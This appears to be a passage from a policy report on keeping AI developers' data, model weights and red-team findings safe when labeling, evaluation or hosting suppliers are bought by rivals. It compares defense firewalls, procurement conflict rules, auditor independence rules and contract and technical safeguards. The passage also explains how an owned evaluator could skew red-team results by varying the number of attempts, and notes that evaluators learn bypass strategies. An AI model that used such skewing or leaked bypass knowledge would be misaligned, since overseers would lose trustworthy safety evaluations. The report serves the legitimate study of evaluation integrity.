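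The FTC doesn't appear to have published any finding from the investigation. Boeing publicly complained about discrimination in selling motors, not a leak, so there is very little evidence on whether the barrier prevented leaks. Boeing also had a commercial reason to criticize a competitor. Still, Boeing wasn't confident enough to bid even with a monitor that had wide powers, and Google reportedly reacted similarly to Meta's stake in Scale.

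In March 2026 Northrop Grumman (2026) asked the FTC to cancel the order, saying it had "dutifully complied" for seven years. It argued that eight new companies had entered the motor business and that ending the order would speed up missile programs by several months. The public version of the petition blacks out the hours Northrop's staff spent on compliance, so outsiders can't judge the burden. Lockheed Martin, another missile builder, replied that none of the newcomers had reached full-rate production and that Northrop was still the only supplier of some large motors, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed opposes Northrop bid to remove firewall on solid rocket motor business* (2026).

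The FTC partly agreed with each side. Newsroom America's *FTC Narrows 2018 Northrop Grumman Order to Large Solid Rocket Motors* (2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, the agency limited the order to competitions involving large motors. The announcement gave few details, and it is unclear whether information that competitors had already shared about smaller motors is still protected. This is a serious weakness for anyone who relies on such an order, because a regulator may narrow it after deciding that a market has become competitive enough, while the owner's staff still have the information clients gave them under the old terms.

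### The case for separating the businesses

Antitrust lawyers call an order like Northrop's a behavioral or conduct remedy, because it governs how a merged company acts. A structural remedy changes who owns what, usually by making the company sell a business. Selling Orbital's motor operations to an independent buyer would have removed the need to monitor the people working in them.

The FTC's study of its merger remedies from 2006 to 2012 offers some support for both approaches. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, according to the FTC (2017). Sales of more limited packages of assets succeeded less often, though most still did. Remedies for vertical mergers like Northrop's also achieved their goals, and these remedies often rely on information barriers. But the study covered only a handful of vertical mergers, and it looked at whether competition survived, so it could have missed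 leaks that had no visible effect on prices or the number of competitors.

The FTC's current chairman is more skeptical of conduct remedies. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, writes that the agency had become too comfortable with conduct remedies that were "difficult or impossible to enforce". He also worries that they turn the FTC into a permanent monitor of individual companies. Northrop quoted his statement in its petition as a reason to lift the restrictions and let it keep the motor business. A regulator that is skeptical of conduct remedies protects clients only if it is willing to block the purchase or require a sale.

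Selling off part of a business can also fail. Ferguson cites the merger of the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway, after which the buyer of the divested stores went bankrupt and Albertsons bought many of them back cheaply. An AI supplier may also be hard to divide. A large labeling firm might serve one developer's rivals through a self-contained unit with its own staff and servers, which a buyer could leave out of the deal. But an evaluator with 30 employees who all work on several clients' models has no such unit, so the only structural remedy may be to stop the purchase.

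The FTC can challenge a purchase under merger law only if it may substantially reduce competition, and the loss of an honest safety test isn't by itself that kind of harm. The FTC also gets no advance notice of many deals. Companies must notify the government of larger purchases of voting shares or assets, but a purchase of non-voting shares, such as Meta's reported stake in Scale, may not require notice. The FTC can still investigate after a deal closes, but by then the new owner may have seen the contractor's files.

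### Conflicts that can disqualify a contractor

Federal purchasing rules come closer to addressing the problem of an evaluator's honesty. Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying goods and services, has long required officials to look for organizational conflicts of interest before they award a contract. A company has such a conflict, whatever its owner's nationality, when its other work or relationships could bias its judgment or give it an unfair advantage. Officials must avoid, neutralize or reduce any significant conflict, and can refuse to award the contract if that isn't possible.

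GAO, which rules on disputes over contract awards as well as auditing agencies, distinguishes three types of conflict. It treats barriers differently in each.

| Conflict | What it could look like at an AI supplier | Whether a barrier is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | A labeling firm has seen a client's plans, and its parent competes with that client | Often, if it is in place before anyone shares the plans |
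| Biased ground rules | An evaluator writes a test that its parent's model will have to pass | Usually not; the company may have to give up one of the jobs |
| Impaired objectivity | An evaluator judges its parent's model, or a competitor's | No; someone without the conflict has to do the judging |

A 1995 protest by Aetna Government Health Plans shows why GAO draws this line. A consulting firm had helped the Defense Department evaluate bids for a health care contract, and a sister company of the firm was a subcontractor in the winning bid. GAO upheld the protest, reasoning that a barrier can resolve a conflict over access to information but is virtually irrelevant when the concern is the evaluator's objectivity.

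The same reasoning applies to a red-teaming firm owned by one developer and hired by another. Even if the barrier keeps everyone at the parent from seeing the client's transcripts, the firm's staff still know who owns the firm and decide how thoroughly to test each model. If each attempt to break a model has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing a serious flaw, 200 attempts will find at least one about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), and 1,000 attempts will do so more than 99 percent of the time. A firm that made 200 attempts on its parent's model and 1,000 on the client's could make two equally flawed models look quite different without falsifying anything or passing secrets across the barrier.

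Publishing the number of attempts would expose that bias but not every bias, because staff also decide which attacks to try and whether a borderline answer counts as a failure. Even a fair evaluator could have trouble persuading a rival of its parent company to believe the results.

#### What contractors must disclose

Two of the regulation's requirements would work well for AI testing. A contractor may not evaluate its own products or a competitor's for the government "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". If a contractor sees other companies' confidential information while advising the government, it must sign agreements with those companies to protect the information and use it only for that job. Those companies can then enforce the agreements themselves instead of relying on the government to enforce its own contract.

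Disclosure has been less consistent because the long-standing rules have no government-wide form like the SF 328, so contracting officers have generally written their own questions and clauses. After the consulting firm McKinsey advised the Food and Drug Administration while also working for opioid makers, Congress passed a law in 2022 that called for standard clauses requiring contractors to disclose relevant information. Regulators proposed some in January 2025, but the government has since been rewriting its purchasing rules more broadly, so the details may change.

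The rules are weakest when ownership changes during a contract, because the main review comes before the award. A buyer that acquires a contractor's assets normally needs the government's agreement to take over the contract, but a buyer that acquires its shares does not, because the contractor is still legally the same company. A purchase of an evaluator's shares could therefore create a disqualifying conflict without triggering a new review, unless the contract requires the evaluator to report it.

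Agency heads can also waive the rules in writing when they think doing so serves the government's interest. This makes sense when only one company can do the work, but it means the protection is weakest in fields where few companies have the expertise, such as frontier AI evaluation.

### Who may own an auditor or a rating agency

Financial auditors face stricter ownership rules because investors rely on their findings, which the company under audit pays for. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-01, an auditor isn't independent if it owns shares in its client. It also loses its independence if the client "has, or has agreed to acquire," a direct investment in the auditing firm.

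If a client agrees to buy its auditor partway through an audit, the wording about an agreement means the auditor stops being independent when the parties sign, which may be months before the sale closes. The client then needs someone else to finish the work. Anthropic's condition that evaluators own no equity in the company they evaluate covers only the first half of this rule, so it wouldn't address a developer that bought the evaluator.

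No such specific ban covers a competitor of the client. But Rule 2-01 also has a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. An auditor controlled by its client's main rival would struggle to pass.

US states also generally require licensed accountants to hold most of an audit firm's ownership and votes. Since about 2021, private equity investors have worked around this rule by splitting firms in two. They leave the audit practice with its accountants and buy the company that does the tax and consulting work. That company often supplies the audit practice with staff, offices and technology, so the accountants keep every vote in the practice but depend on a business the investors control. Some foreign owners of US defense contractors similarly regained influence by lending money to companies they weren't allowed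 to run.

Rules for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, treat controlling owners differently from smaller ones. The SEC's Rule 17g-5 prohibits an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating of a company that controls it. An agency would therefore have to stop rating a company that bought control of it. For smaller stakes, the rules mostly require disclosure and internal controls. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, has long been the largest shareholder in Moody's, with more than a tenth of the shares, and Moody's rates Berkshire's debt.

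The EU is stricter about large minority investors. A rating agency there may not issue a rating if a shareholder with at least 10 percent of the agency also owns at least 10 percent of the company being rated. If the conflict affects a published rating, the agency must disclose this immediately and consider whether to revise or withdraw the rating. Evaluators of AI models need a similar rule for finished reports, because a developer may buy an evaluator and keep citing its earlier favorable results.

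The SEC also limits how much a credit rating agency can depend on one customer. An agency can't rate a company at that company's request if the company supplied 10 percent or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. The same limit would be unworkable for most AI evaluators because very few companies build frontier models, and an evaluator with ten or fewer paying clients must get at least 10 percent of its revenue from one of them. Grants or a shared fund could reduce the problem, although a dominant donor would create the same dependence.

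### Independence terms for AI evaluators

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If an auditor has to be independent only when the developer hires it, the requirement would not stop a rival from buying the auditor the next day. The SEC's rule avoids this problem by applying throughout the engagement, and Illinois regulators would do well to read their law the same way.

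Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest models are expected to use "independent external evaluators" in many cases. An evaluator would stop being external if the developer bought it. A purchase by the developer's rival is harder to classify, because the evaluator would still be external to the company whose model it tests. The code doesn't appear to limit who can own an evaluator or specify what should happen if one is sold during an evaluation. It makes an exception for developers that search early and still can't find a suitable evaluator, so a model might go without an outside test if a sale removed one of the few qualified firms.

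AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires only disclosure when a competitor owns part of an evaluator. If an evaluator were sold to a competitor, the disclosure would give readers a reason to doubt its results, but AEF-1 would neither require the evaluator to stop work nor give its client a way to recover confidential material.

Disclosure may also help readers less than it seems to. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. The effect may well be smaller for AI testing, because professional evaluators have reputations to protect and their readers include experts who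 can check some of the work. But those readers often can't see the transcripts or the unreleased model, so they have little basis for deciding how much to discount a score.

A ban on control by the developer under test, or by one of its direct competitors, would be easier to apply. But a small firm might struggle to raise money under such a ban, because AI developers are among the investors most willing to pay for a good evaluator. The ban could still allow passive minority stakes without board seats, vetoes or access to clients' files.

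## Contract terms and technical limits that clients can set themselves

An AI developer can write rules about ownership into its supplier contracts without waiting for a regulator. A contract can cover a domestic rival, a minority investor or a departing founder, and its protections can start before a sale closes. Most agreements between large developers and their suppliers are confidential, but some standard terms are public, and these contain detailed rules on security but little about ownership.

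Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) is the default contract for clients that haven't negotiated their own. It lets either side transfer the contract in a merger or acquisition without the other's consent. A client that transfers the contract must promptly tell Scale, but Scale has no matching duty to tell its clients. Google and OpenAI probably had separate agreements. A smaller developer on the standard terms would have had no contractual right to be told about Meta's stake.

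### Defining a change of control

Many contracts forbid a supplier to assign (transfer) the contract without consent. This may not cover a purchase of the supplier's shares, because the contract stays with the same company. *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), a guide for buyers from the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that a reverse triangular merger may not be covered either. In that structure, the buyer's shell company merges into the supplier, which survives as the buyer's subsidiary. Many contracts address both cases by treating any change of control as an assignment.

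The contract then has to define control. Scale's terms define it as the ability to direct a company's management and policies. According to *Change of Control Clause*, an advice page from the legal software company GC AI, suppliers are better off with a high threshold, commonly a majority of the votes, and an exception for financing rounds. Meta's purchase would probably have fallen outside both definitions.

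A definition for AI suppliers could set a lower threshold for the client's competitors and apply when:

- anyone gains a majority of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board
- a competitor gains 5 percent of any class of shares, a board or observer seat, or a veto
- a founder or project leader named in the contract goes to work for a competitor
- at a nonprofit, most of the board changes within a year or one funder starts to provide most of the income

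Lawyers disagree more about how a contract should address who runs a supplier than about whether the client may care. Sidley's *Change of Control?* (2020) notes that a client may not want to risk working with new managers, especially if the product would be hard to replace. MHCLG's *Model Services Contract* (2025), a template from the British housing ministry, names key staff and limits the supplier's freedom to remove them. A contract cannot stop those people from resigning, but it can give the client other rights if they leave for a rival.

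Even this definition would miss a rival that lends the supplier money or becomes its largest customer. As a useful backup, the ministry's template requires the supplier to promptly report any actual, perceived or potential conflict of interest, including one it expects, and lets the ministry end the contract at once if no reasonable step would resolve the conflict. But this relies on the supplier to decide what looks like a conflict.

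### Ownership tests that developers already use

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) already requires suppliers with access to certain data to promise that "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, and people or companies tied to them don't own 50 percent or more of the supplier, directly or indirectly. The supplier must notify OpenAI immediately if that changes. But this requirement comes from a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data about Americans and government-related data, so a supplier that held only grading rubrics or red-team transcripts probably wouldn't have to make the promise.

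OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), written for subcontractors that provide services such as consulting, goes further by requiring the subcontractor to promise that it isn't a covered person under the same rule, whatever data it handles. Its staff also can't do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI approves. This is the closest published term to a rule about competitors, but it applies to individuals, so a subcontractor owned by a rival lab could comply by assigning a dedicated team to OpenAI.

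Anthropic's ownership test applies to its customers. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organizations that are controlled, through ownership, from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China. This includes any organization more than 50 percent owned by companies based in those places, wherever it operates. Anthropic's terms already prohibited use in China, and the update extended the restriction to subsidiaries elsewhere based on who owns them, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

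Anthropic argues that governments can compel such companies to share data, whatever their employees would prefer, and this reasoning applies equally well to suppliers. Yet Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a matching rule for the companies that label its data or test its models. An evaluator that needs Anthropic's services might fall under the customer rule, depending on the terms of its access. Neither developer has published a test for suppliers in which a competitor owns a stake.

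### Notice and the secrecy of sale talks

OpenAI's suppliers must give advance notice of material changes to their infrastructure, data flows or security that could affect OpenAI's data. A change of owner isn't on the list, and a supplier could argue that new shareholders alter none of these things.

The supplier data addendum from OpenAI (2023) is a better model. It requires a supplier to give 30 days' notice before a new subprocessor (another company that handles the data for it) starts work. OpenAI may object for any reason and can end the contract if the two sides can't resolve the objection. After a sale, these terms would cover a new parent company if the supplier asked it to help with the work, but not if the parent only gave orders to the supplier's managers. A developer could require the same notice, with the same right to object, before a supplier changes owners.

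Sellers have good reasons to keep sale talks secret. Staff and clients may leave if they hear about a possible sale, and many talks fail. A client that competes with the bidder might use the news to make its own offer or hire the supplier's best people. If a party to the deal has publicly traded shares, telling a few clients early also creates a risk of insider trading.

But a client's material can be at risk before anyone signs an acquisition deal. Reed Smith's *AI deals, no illusions* advises buyers to examine a target's customer contracts before closing and to map the personal data the target uses for training and evaluation. A rival that carried out this review could learn what a developer was ordering even if it never bought the supplier.

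A contract can set safeguards for each stage of a sale. As soon as talks with a competitor begin, the supplier would keep the client's orders and materials from the bidder's staff and let only outside lawyers read the contract. The supplier can do this without giving notice, so it doesn't endanger the talks. When the deal is signed, the supplier would name the buyer and then wait at least 30 days before closing. The contract has to require the wait because some deals are signed and closed on the same day.

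For tests of an unreleased model, 30 days may be too late. Before signing the deal, the supplier could tell one lawyer at the developer, under a promise of secrecy, who could then stop further access. Colleagues might guess the reason, which would weaken the secrecy. The US government gets early notice of talks between defense contractors and foreign buyers, but it doesn't usually compete with the buyer, as an AI developer might.

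### Consent, termination and a freeze on new data

British public bodies buy services under Crown Commercial Service's *CCS General Terms* (2025), which let the buyer end a contract immediately if the supplier changes control without prior written approval. The supplier must then pay the reasonable cost of replacing its work for the rest of the contract period. The terms apply the same test to subcontractors, which would matter for a labeling firm that passes work to smaller firms.

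The strength of a consent right depends on its wording. According to Mayer Brown, a company can challenge a refusal if the contract bars the other side from withholding consent unreasonably, but if consent is at the other side's sole discretion, that side can demand concessions. Mayer Brown is writing about hosts that hold this right over their AI customers. A developer needs the reverse, a right that applies when someone buys the host, but it may be unable to use it because moving a model to other chips takes engineering work and spare capacity is scarce.

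Sidley suggests that a client's termination right can deter a competitor from buying a supplier if the client accounts for much of the supplier's business. Google accounted for about 17 percent of Scale's revenue in 2024, but Meta still went ahead with its deal with Scale. A client's refusal to consent doesn't normally undo a sale either.

As a milder step, a developer can freeze new data transfers while it investigates. The British terms let a buyer suspend a contract for any period and get the work done elsewhere. Developers already pause work after security failures. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that Meta paused its work with the data supplier Mercor in 2026 after a breach.

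The contract should also suspend any minimum purchase during the freeze, which could otherwise be expensive. Under Scale's standard terms, a client can stop sending material, but it generally can't end the contract while an order is active, and fees are non-refundable. The freeze should cover archived files too, so that nobody opens them except to finish agreed work.

### Return, deletion and inspection

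OpenAI's data addendum requires a supplier to delete or return all of OpenAI's data, and certify that it has done so, when OpenAI asks in writing or the contract ends. No data may remain recoverable on media that the supplier or its subprocessors control. OpenAI could therefore make this request when it learns of a sale, without ending the contract. But the addendum sets no deadline, so the supplier could still hold the data when the new owner takes over.

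The professional services terms, by contrast, require the subcontractor to keep confidential data for seven years unless the contract or a data plan sets another period. The definition of confidential data covers far more than billing records, which there may be good reasons to keep that long. OpenAI's right to inspect ends one year after the contract does. A subcontractor could therefore change owners while still holding the data, long after OpenAI's right to inspect had ended.

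Scale's standard terms contain no general duty to return or delete a client's materials. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026) advises clients to ask for deletion duties that cover subcontractors, and for written certification. A certificate is more useful if it lists the systems searched and any copies that remain. An officer of the supplier should sign it before the acquisition closes, because afterward that officer may report to the buyer.

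Inspection can help verify deletion only where there is a trace to check. OpenAI or its auditor may review a supplier's records and facilities on reasonable notice. That review could confirm that a particular folder is gone, but not that nobody copied it to a private laptop first.

### Handover and duties for the new owner

A client that leaves a contractor still needs the work to continue. The British terms require a supplier whose contract ends over an unapproved sale to cooperate fully in the handover, at no cost to the client. The Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 10 (Exit Management)* requires each side to appoint an exit manager and includes a template for an "ethical wall agreement", a form of information barrier. These terms would work well for a labeling firm, which can pass on its instructions and unfinished examples. They would help less with a red-teaming firm,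 which can hand over its transcripts but not the skill of its staff.

The supplier's promises don't automatically bind its new owner. Scale's terms bind "successors", but a company that buys Scale's shares isn't a successor, because Scale is still the party to the contract.

Ordinary confidentiality terms may even help a new owner see client materials. Scale's terms let it share a client's confidential information with employees of its affiliates who need it for a permitted purpose, such as improving Scale's own products and machine learning models. A company that bought control of Scale would become an affiliate, so its engineers could argue that they were allowed to see client materials. Meta probably couldn't make this argument, because it would have to be able to direct Scale's management to count as an affiliate.

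The contract can require the supplier to have the buyer sign a separate agreement with the client before the sale closes. In it, the buyer would promise not to seek or use the client's material or press evaluators to change their findings, and to obtain the same promises from any later buyer. A supplier that closed the sale without this agreement would be in breach, but the client would have to sue a company that its rival already owned.

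### Technical limits

Technical limits don't depend on a lawsuit, because they reduce what the supplier holds or can open.

| Measure | What it protects | What it can't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's systems | Weights, unreleased models and transcripts | What testers remember; an evaluator's secret questions |
| Short-lived credentials | Future access to a model | Answers the supplier has already saved |
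| Splitting work among suppliers | The developer's overall plans | The part each supplier sees |
| Client-held encryption keys | Archives, backups and stored checkpoints | Anything staff must read to do the work |
| Secure hardware | Weights on a host's machines | The model's answers once they leave the machine |
| Logs of copying | No material directly, but they help trace copied files | Photographs, memory and unlogged devices |

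OpenAI's professional services terms make the first measure the default for its customers' data, which must stay in systems the customer manages unless the customer approves a transfer in writing. A subcontractor that wants to hold the data must submit a storage and deletion plan at least 15 days ahead. A developer could apply the same rule to evaluators, but the developer might then see their held-out questions and could train a model on them. An evaluator could keep the questions on its own machines and send them one at a time, though the developer could still record each one.

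A short-lived credential stops working after hours or days unless the developer renews it. The thief who took METR's key ran up roughly $29,000 in usage a day, so a key that expired daily might have limited the loss to about that amount, provided the thief couldn't renew it. If the contractor is sold, the developer can stop renewing its credentials. OpenAI's professional services terms set a similar limit by allowing a person access only while they are on an approved staffing plan.

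Splitting work among suppliers limits how much a rival can get by buying one of them, but it does not necessarily reduce the expected loss. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival buys any given supplier during a project. If one supplier holds everything, there is a 5 percent chance of losing it all. If five suppliers hold a fifth each, and the chances are independent, the chance that a rival buys at least one is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵), but it would usually get only a fifth of the material. The expected share lost is 5 percent either way. Splitting is therefore worthwhile when the whole reveals more than its parts, as a full set of training orders does. Splitting work on an attack that works on many models is a bad idea, because every supplier that knows the attack can leak all of it.

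When the client holds the encryption keys, the supplier stores only encrypted files and the client decides when to unlock them. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups the supplier has forgotten. OpenAI's published terms require encryption but leave the supplier to manage the keys, so a new owner could gain control of both the files and the keys. But labelers have to read prompts to grade them, so client-held keys suit an experiment-tracking firm's archive much better than a labeling firm's daily work.

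Secure hardware extends this protection to data in use. The processor produces a signed record of the software it is running, and the developer's system releases the key only if the record matches approved software. If a new owner installed unapproved software, the weights would stay encrypted. But the owner of a data center can open the machines and attach equipment, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand that.

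Logs can show who opened or copied a file and when. OpenAI requires suppliers to provide logs on request and to link privileged actions, such as those of system administrators, to named people. A new owner could alter or withhold logs on its own servers, so the supplier should send the developer a copy of the logs in real time. The developer should also look for unusual downloads in the weeks before a sale.

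### What deletion leaves behind

OpenAI's supplier security terms let a supplier keep backup copies until its normal schedule deletes them. The data addendum has no such exception and overrides conflicting terms, so the stricter rule probably applies where a contract includes both. A developer that relied only on the security terms could have its data in a new owner's backups for months.

Derived datasets are harder for clients to control because the supplier may own them. Scale's standard terms let it create aggregated, anonymized and de-identified data from clients' materials and count the result as Scale's technology. Removing a client's name from a thousand grading rubrics wouldn't stop a rival from learning what good answers look like. Scale may also use the original materials to improve its models, and both clauses survive the end of the contract. Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations When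 Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models* (2026) notes more generally that a client can own its data and still lose control of how the vendor uses it.

The protection a contract gives depends largely on how it defines the data. OpenAI's older supplier terms cover information that the supplier "received or collected", which might leave out an evaluator's own notes on a model's weaknesses. The 2026 professional services terms also cover what a subcontractor generates. Developers should use the broader wording for safety data, but evaluators need to keep enough of their own records to defend their published findings.

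Deleting a dataset doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. National Law Review advises that a contract should settle who owns a model customized on a client's data, who may use it, and what happens to it when the contract ends. The most dependable remedy is to delete the model and retrain without the data, but that could cost far more than the original job, so it is cheaper to forbid training on the data from the start.

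Staff knowledge can't be deleted. The British housing ministry's template expressly lets each side keep using ideas and know-how gained during the work, as long as this doesn't disclose confidential information. That rule is reasonable for most services, but someone at an AI supplier who knows that a training method failed can steer a rival away from it without disclosing a file. Reed Smith notes that California, home to many AI companies, generally won't enforce non-compete agreements, with exceptions such as the sale of a business. The firm also recommends "structured knowledge transfer sessions" after an acquisition, so a client's contract should keep its projects out of those sessions.

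#### Evidence on verifying deletion

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI suppliers that certified deletion had deleted everything. OpenAI's terms refer to a recognized US standard for erasing media. An inspector can check that a particular disk holds nothing readable, but inspecting known disks cannot rule out a copy elsewhere.

It is also difficult to tell whether a finished model was trained on a client's data, and statistical tests for this have had limited success on large language models. A client can improve its chances by planting unique, invented records in the data it sends. If a rival's model later completes one of them, the client has strong evidence that someone trained on the data. If it doesn't, the client learns little, because the rival may have filtered those records out.

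### Whether contracts are enough

The best argument for relying on contracts is that they are quick to change and can cover cases that no regulator handles. A developer can name its competitors, set its own thresholds and demand deletion within days. Large developers also have the bargaining power to get such terms, as OpenAI's long list of supplier duties suggests.

Enforcement is much weaker. Scale's standard terms cap its liability at six months of the client's fees, with no stated exception for leaked secrets. A developer that paid $1 million a year could recover at most $500,000, whatever the leak cost it. Under the same formula, OpenAI could recover nothing from Transluce, which charges it no fee. The British terms set a higher cap, the greater of £5 million and 150 percent of yearly charges, but exclude lost profits and business opportunities, which could be a developer's main losses.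 A higher cap also wouldn't help much if a small evaluator couldn't pay.

A court order to stop the misuse would be more useful than money, but it may come too late. Scale's terms allow either side to seek an immediate order over a breach of confidentiality. Another clause sends most disputes to private arbitration after 15 business days of talks, and its exceptions don't clearly include leaked secrets. The client might first have to argue about where to bring its case, and the new owner could copy the files in minutes. The client would also need evidence that the new owner had taken something.

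Clients can make enforcement easier by attaching consequences to breaches they can observe. The contract could set a fixed payment for late notice or a missing deletion certificate, so that the client needn't prove a leak. The payment should reflect a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

Small suppliers can fairly object to the strictest terms, because a startup might struggle to find a buyer or even an investor if ten clients could each veto a sale. GC AI advises companies that may be bought to accept termination rights only when the buyer is a direct competitor. This is a sensible limit, but it wouldn't let clients terminate if a foreign state's investment fund bought the supplier. Notice and deletion rights should apply to every buyer, since they place little burden on an honest supplier and don't let a client block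 the sale.

Small developers may have to accept a supplier's standard terms because a large host is unlikely to rewrite its contract for them. A developer that can't negotiate a deletion clause can still remove its name from prompts, keep its most revealing rubrics in-house, and give outside testers a key that expires each night.

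## Adapting the defense agreements to AI suppliers

A good arrangement for AI suppliers would cover almost any buyer, as a contract can, and carry a penalty nearly as strong as losing a clearance. Contracts alone are hard to enforce, and the defense system doesn't cover most American buyers.

### Proposals so far

Nobody appears to have published a plan for applying the full set of FOCI agreements to AI suppliers. The closest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed evaluators to assess them at least every six months. An evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Commerce Department would have to revoke its license if a "material change" compromised that independence. The evaluator's sale to an AI developer would almost certainly count as such a change. LegiScan's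 *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

The bill leaves large gaps. It covers labeling firms only if they do part of an assessment as subcontractors. A foreign state's investment fund with no AI holdings could buy a licensed evaluator without obviously failing the independence test. The bill would make privately held developers name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of them, but it leaves the disclosure rules for evaluators to later regulations.

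Other measures are narrower. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, asked the Commerce Department to require ownership disclosures from American companies in its AI export program if an entity from a foreign adversary holds 10 percent or more of them, and perhaps to exclude some of those companies. In Illinois, neither a large developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Morrison Foerster. This stops a developer from owning its own auditor but not from owning a rival's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 under which evaluators can earn a state designation by showing expertise and independence. Developers don't have to use a designated evaluator. A New York State Senate bill would accredit evaluators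 partly on their ability to handle conflicts of interest.

Some security proposals focus on employees. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for adapting government background checks for people in sensitive jobs at AI labs. That would help against spies, but the checks wouldn't reveal who has the power to dismiss those employees.

None of these proposals covers what should happen to clients' material when a supplier changes owners. The thresholds, deadlines and arrangements below are this report's own suggestions unless credited to someone else.

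### Protected material

A defense contractor knows what to protect because a government official has classified it. No official has that authority over private developers' data, so developers would have to mark the data they want their suppliers to protect. Developers would be tempted to mark everything, since the supplier bears most of the cost of protecting it.

A short list of protected material would limit what the agreements cover. The top level could hold model weights, access keys to models without safeguards, and working attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learn "bypass strategies, and classifier vulnerabilities" that would help an adversary, which is a good reason to include the attacks. A second level could hold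 grading rubrics, training orders and answers from unreleased models. Invoices and staffing plans would need only ordinary confidentiality.

Most marks should expire. The mark on an attack could drop a level once the developer fixes the flaw it exploits, unless the attack also works on other models. Evaluators also need the right to mark their own held-out test questions, which their clients shouldn't see either.

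### Which owners to report

The defense trigger covers only foreign interests. For AI suppliers, it should cover two more kinds of owner.

| Prospective owner | What the supplier should report | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign person | 5 percent of any class of shares, a board or observer seat, or a veto | Close to what cleared contractors already report |
| Developer that competes with a client | The same, plus a large loan or the hiring of a founder or senior manager | A rival can learn a client's plans without controlling the supplier |
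| Developer whose models the supplier tests | Any direct stake or loan | Even a small stake gives the evaluator a reason to please it |

Stakes held through an index fund shouldn't count as a conflict of interest, or nearly everyone with a pension would have one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, raises this problem and suggests adapting existing rules on auditors' investments.

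Influence through sales is harder to define because evaluators have so few possible clients. The defense system offers a precedent, as Brower and Capito report that DCSA has started to mitigate foreign influence from commercial relationships by writing terms for each case.

A supplier should report talks with a bidder once they become serious, as cleared contractors must. The report should go first to a neutral body, because clients may compete with the bidder. That body could keep the bidder away from client files and decide when clients should be told.

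An AI supplier could report a proposed ownership change before the full paperwork is ready. At a March 2026 meeting, an industry representative asked DCSA for more than the current 30 days to report significant changes in foreign influence, and proposed sending a quick email in the meantime (Information Security Oversight Office, 2026). Similarly, an AI supplier could have three business days to name the bidder and the rights the bidder wants, and 30 days to send full ownership documents.

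### Approving the directors

Independent directors would suit labeling firms and hosts, whose clients mainly fear leaks. They wouldn't need security clearances, but they should sign confidentiality agreements with each client and own no shares in the buyer or the clients. The ban on owning shares could shrink the pool of candidates considerably because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, many experts own equity in AI developers. A board with three such directors would probably need only one technical expert.

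Deciding who would approve the directors is harder. Clients understand the risks, but they compete with the buyer and might choose directors who would run the buyer's investment badly. If the supplier is an evaluator, its clients would also be choosing the board of the company that tests them.

A government agency would also have conflicts of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to give the government a stake and hopes other labs will do the same. A government that owned part of OpenAI would gain financially from favorable safety findings. The government has also been in litigation with Anthropic. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict how its technology is used. Officials in such a dispute with a company shouldn't choose the people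 who guard its secrets.

An independent licensing body seems the best choice. Kalkar and colleagues argue that it need not be governmental, and cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees. They would also bar AI companies from helping manage the fund that pays evaluators. An earlier version of California's law would not have excluded AI companies from its standards commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission with two seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI.

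The supplier would nominate directors and the licensing body would approve them. Clients could object to a documented conflict but couldn't choose a replacement.

Directors' pay also needs protection from the owner. Kalkar and colleagues describe the irrevocable trust through which Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Separate trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. The Oversight Board still depends on Meta to refill the trust, so a buyer of an AI supplier should pay the directors' fees for the whole term when the sale closes.

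### Controls on daily work

The plans that separate a contractor's networks, visitors and shared services from its parent's are the easiest part of the defense agreements to copy, because they work for any kind of secret. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI labs adopt technology control plans, adapted to log users' prompts and the model's responses. Ordinary access logs record who opened a file, but a model can produce controlled information that no file contains. Red-teaming firms should keep the same logs.

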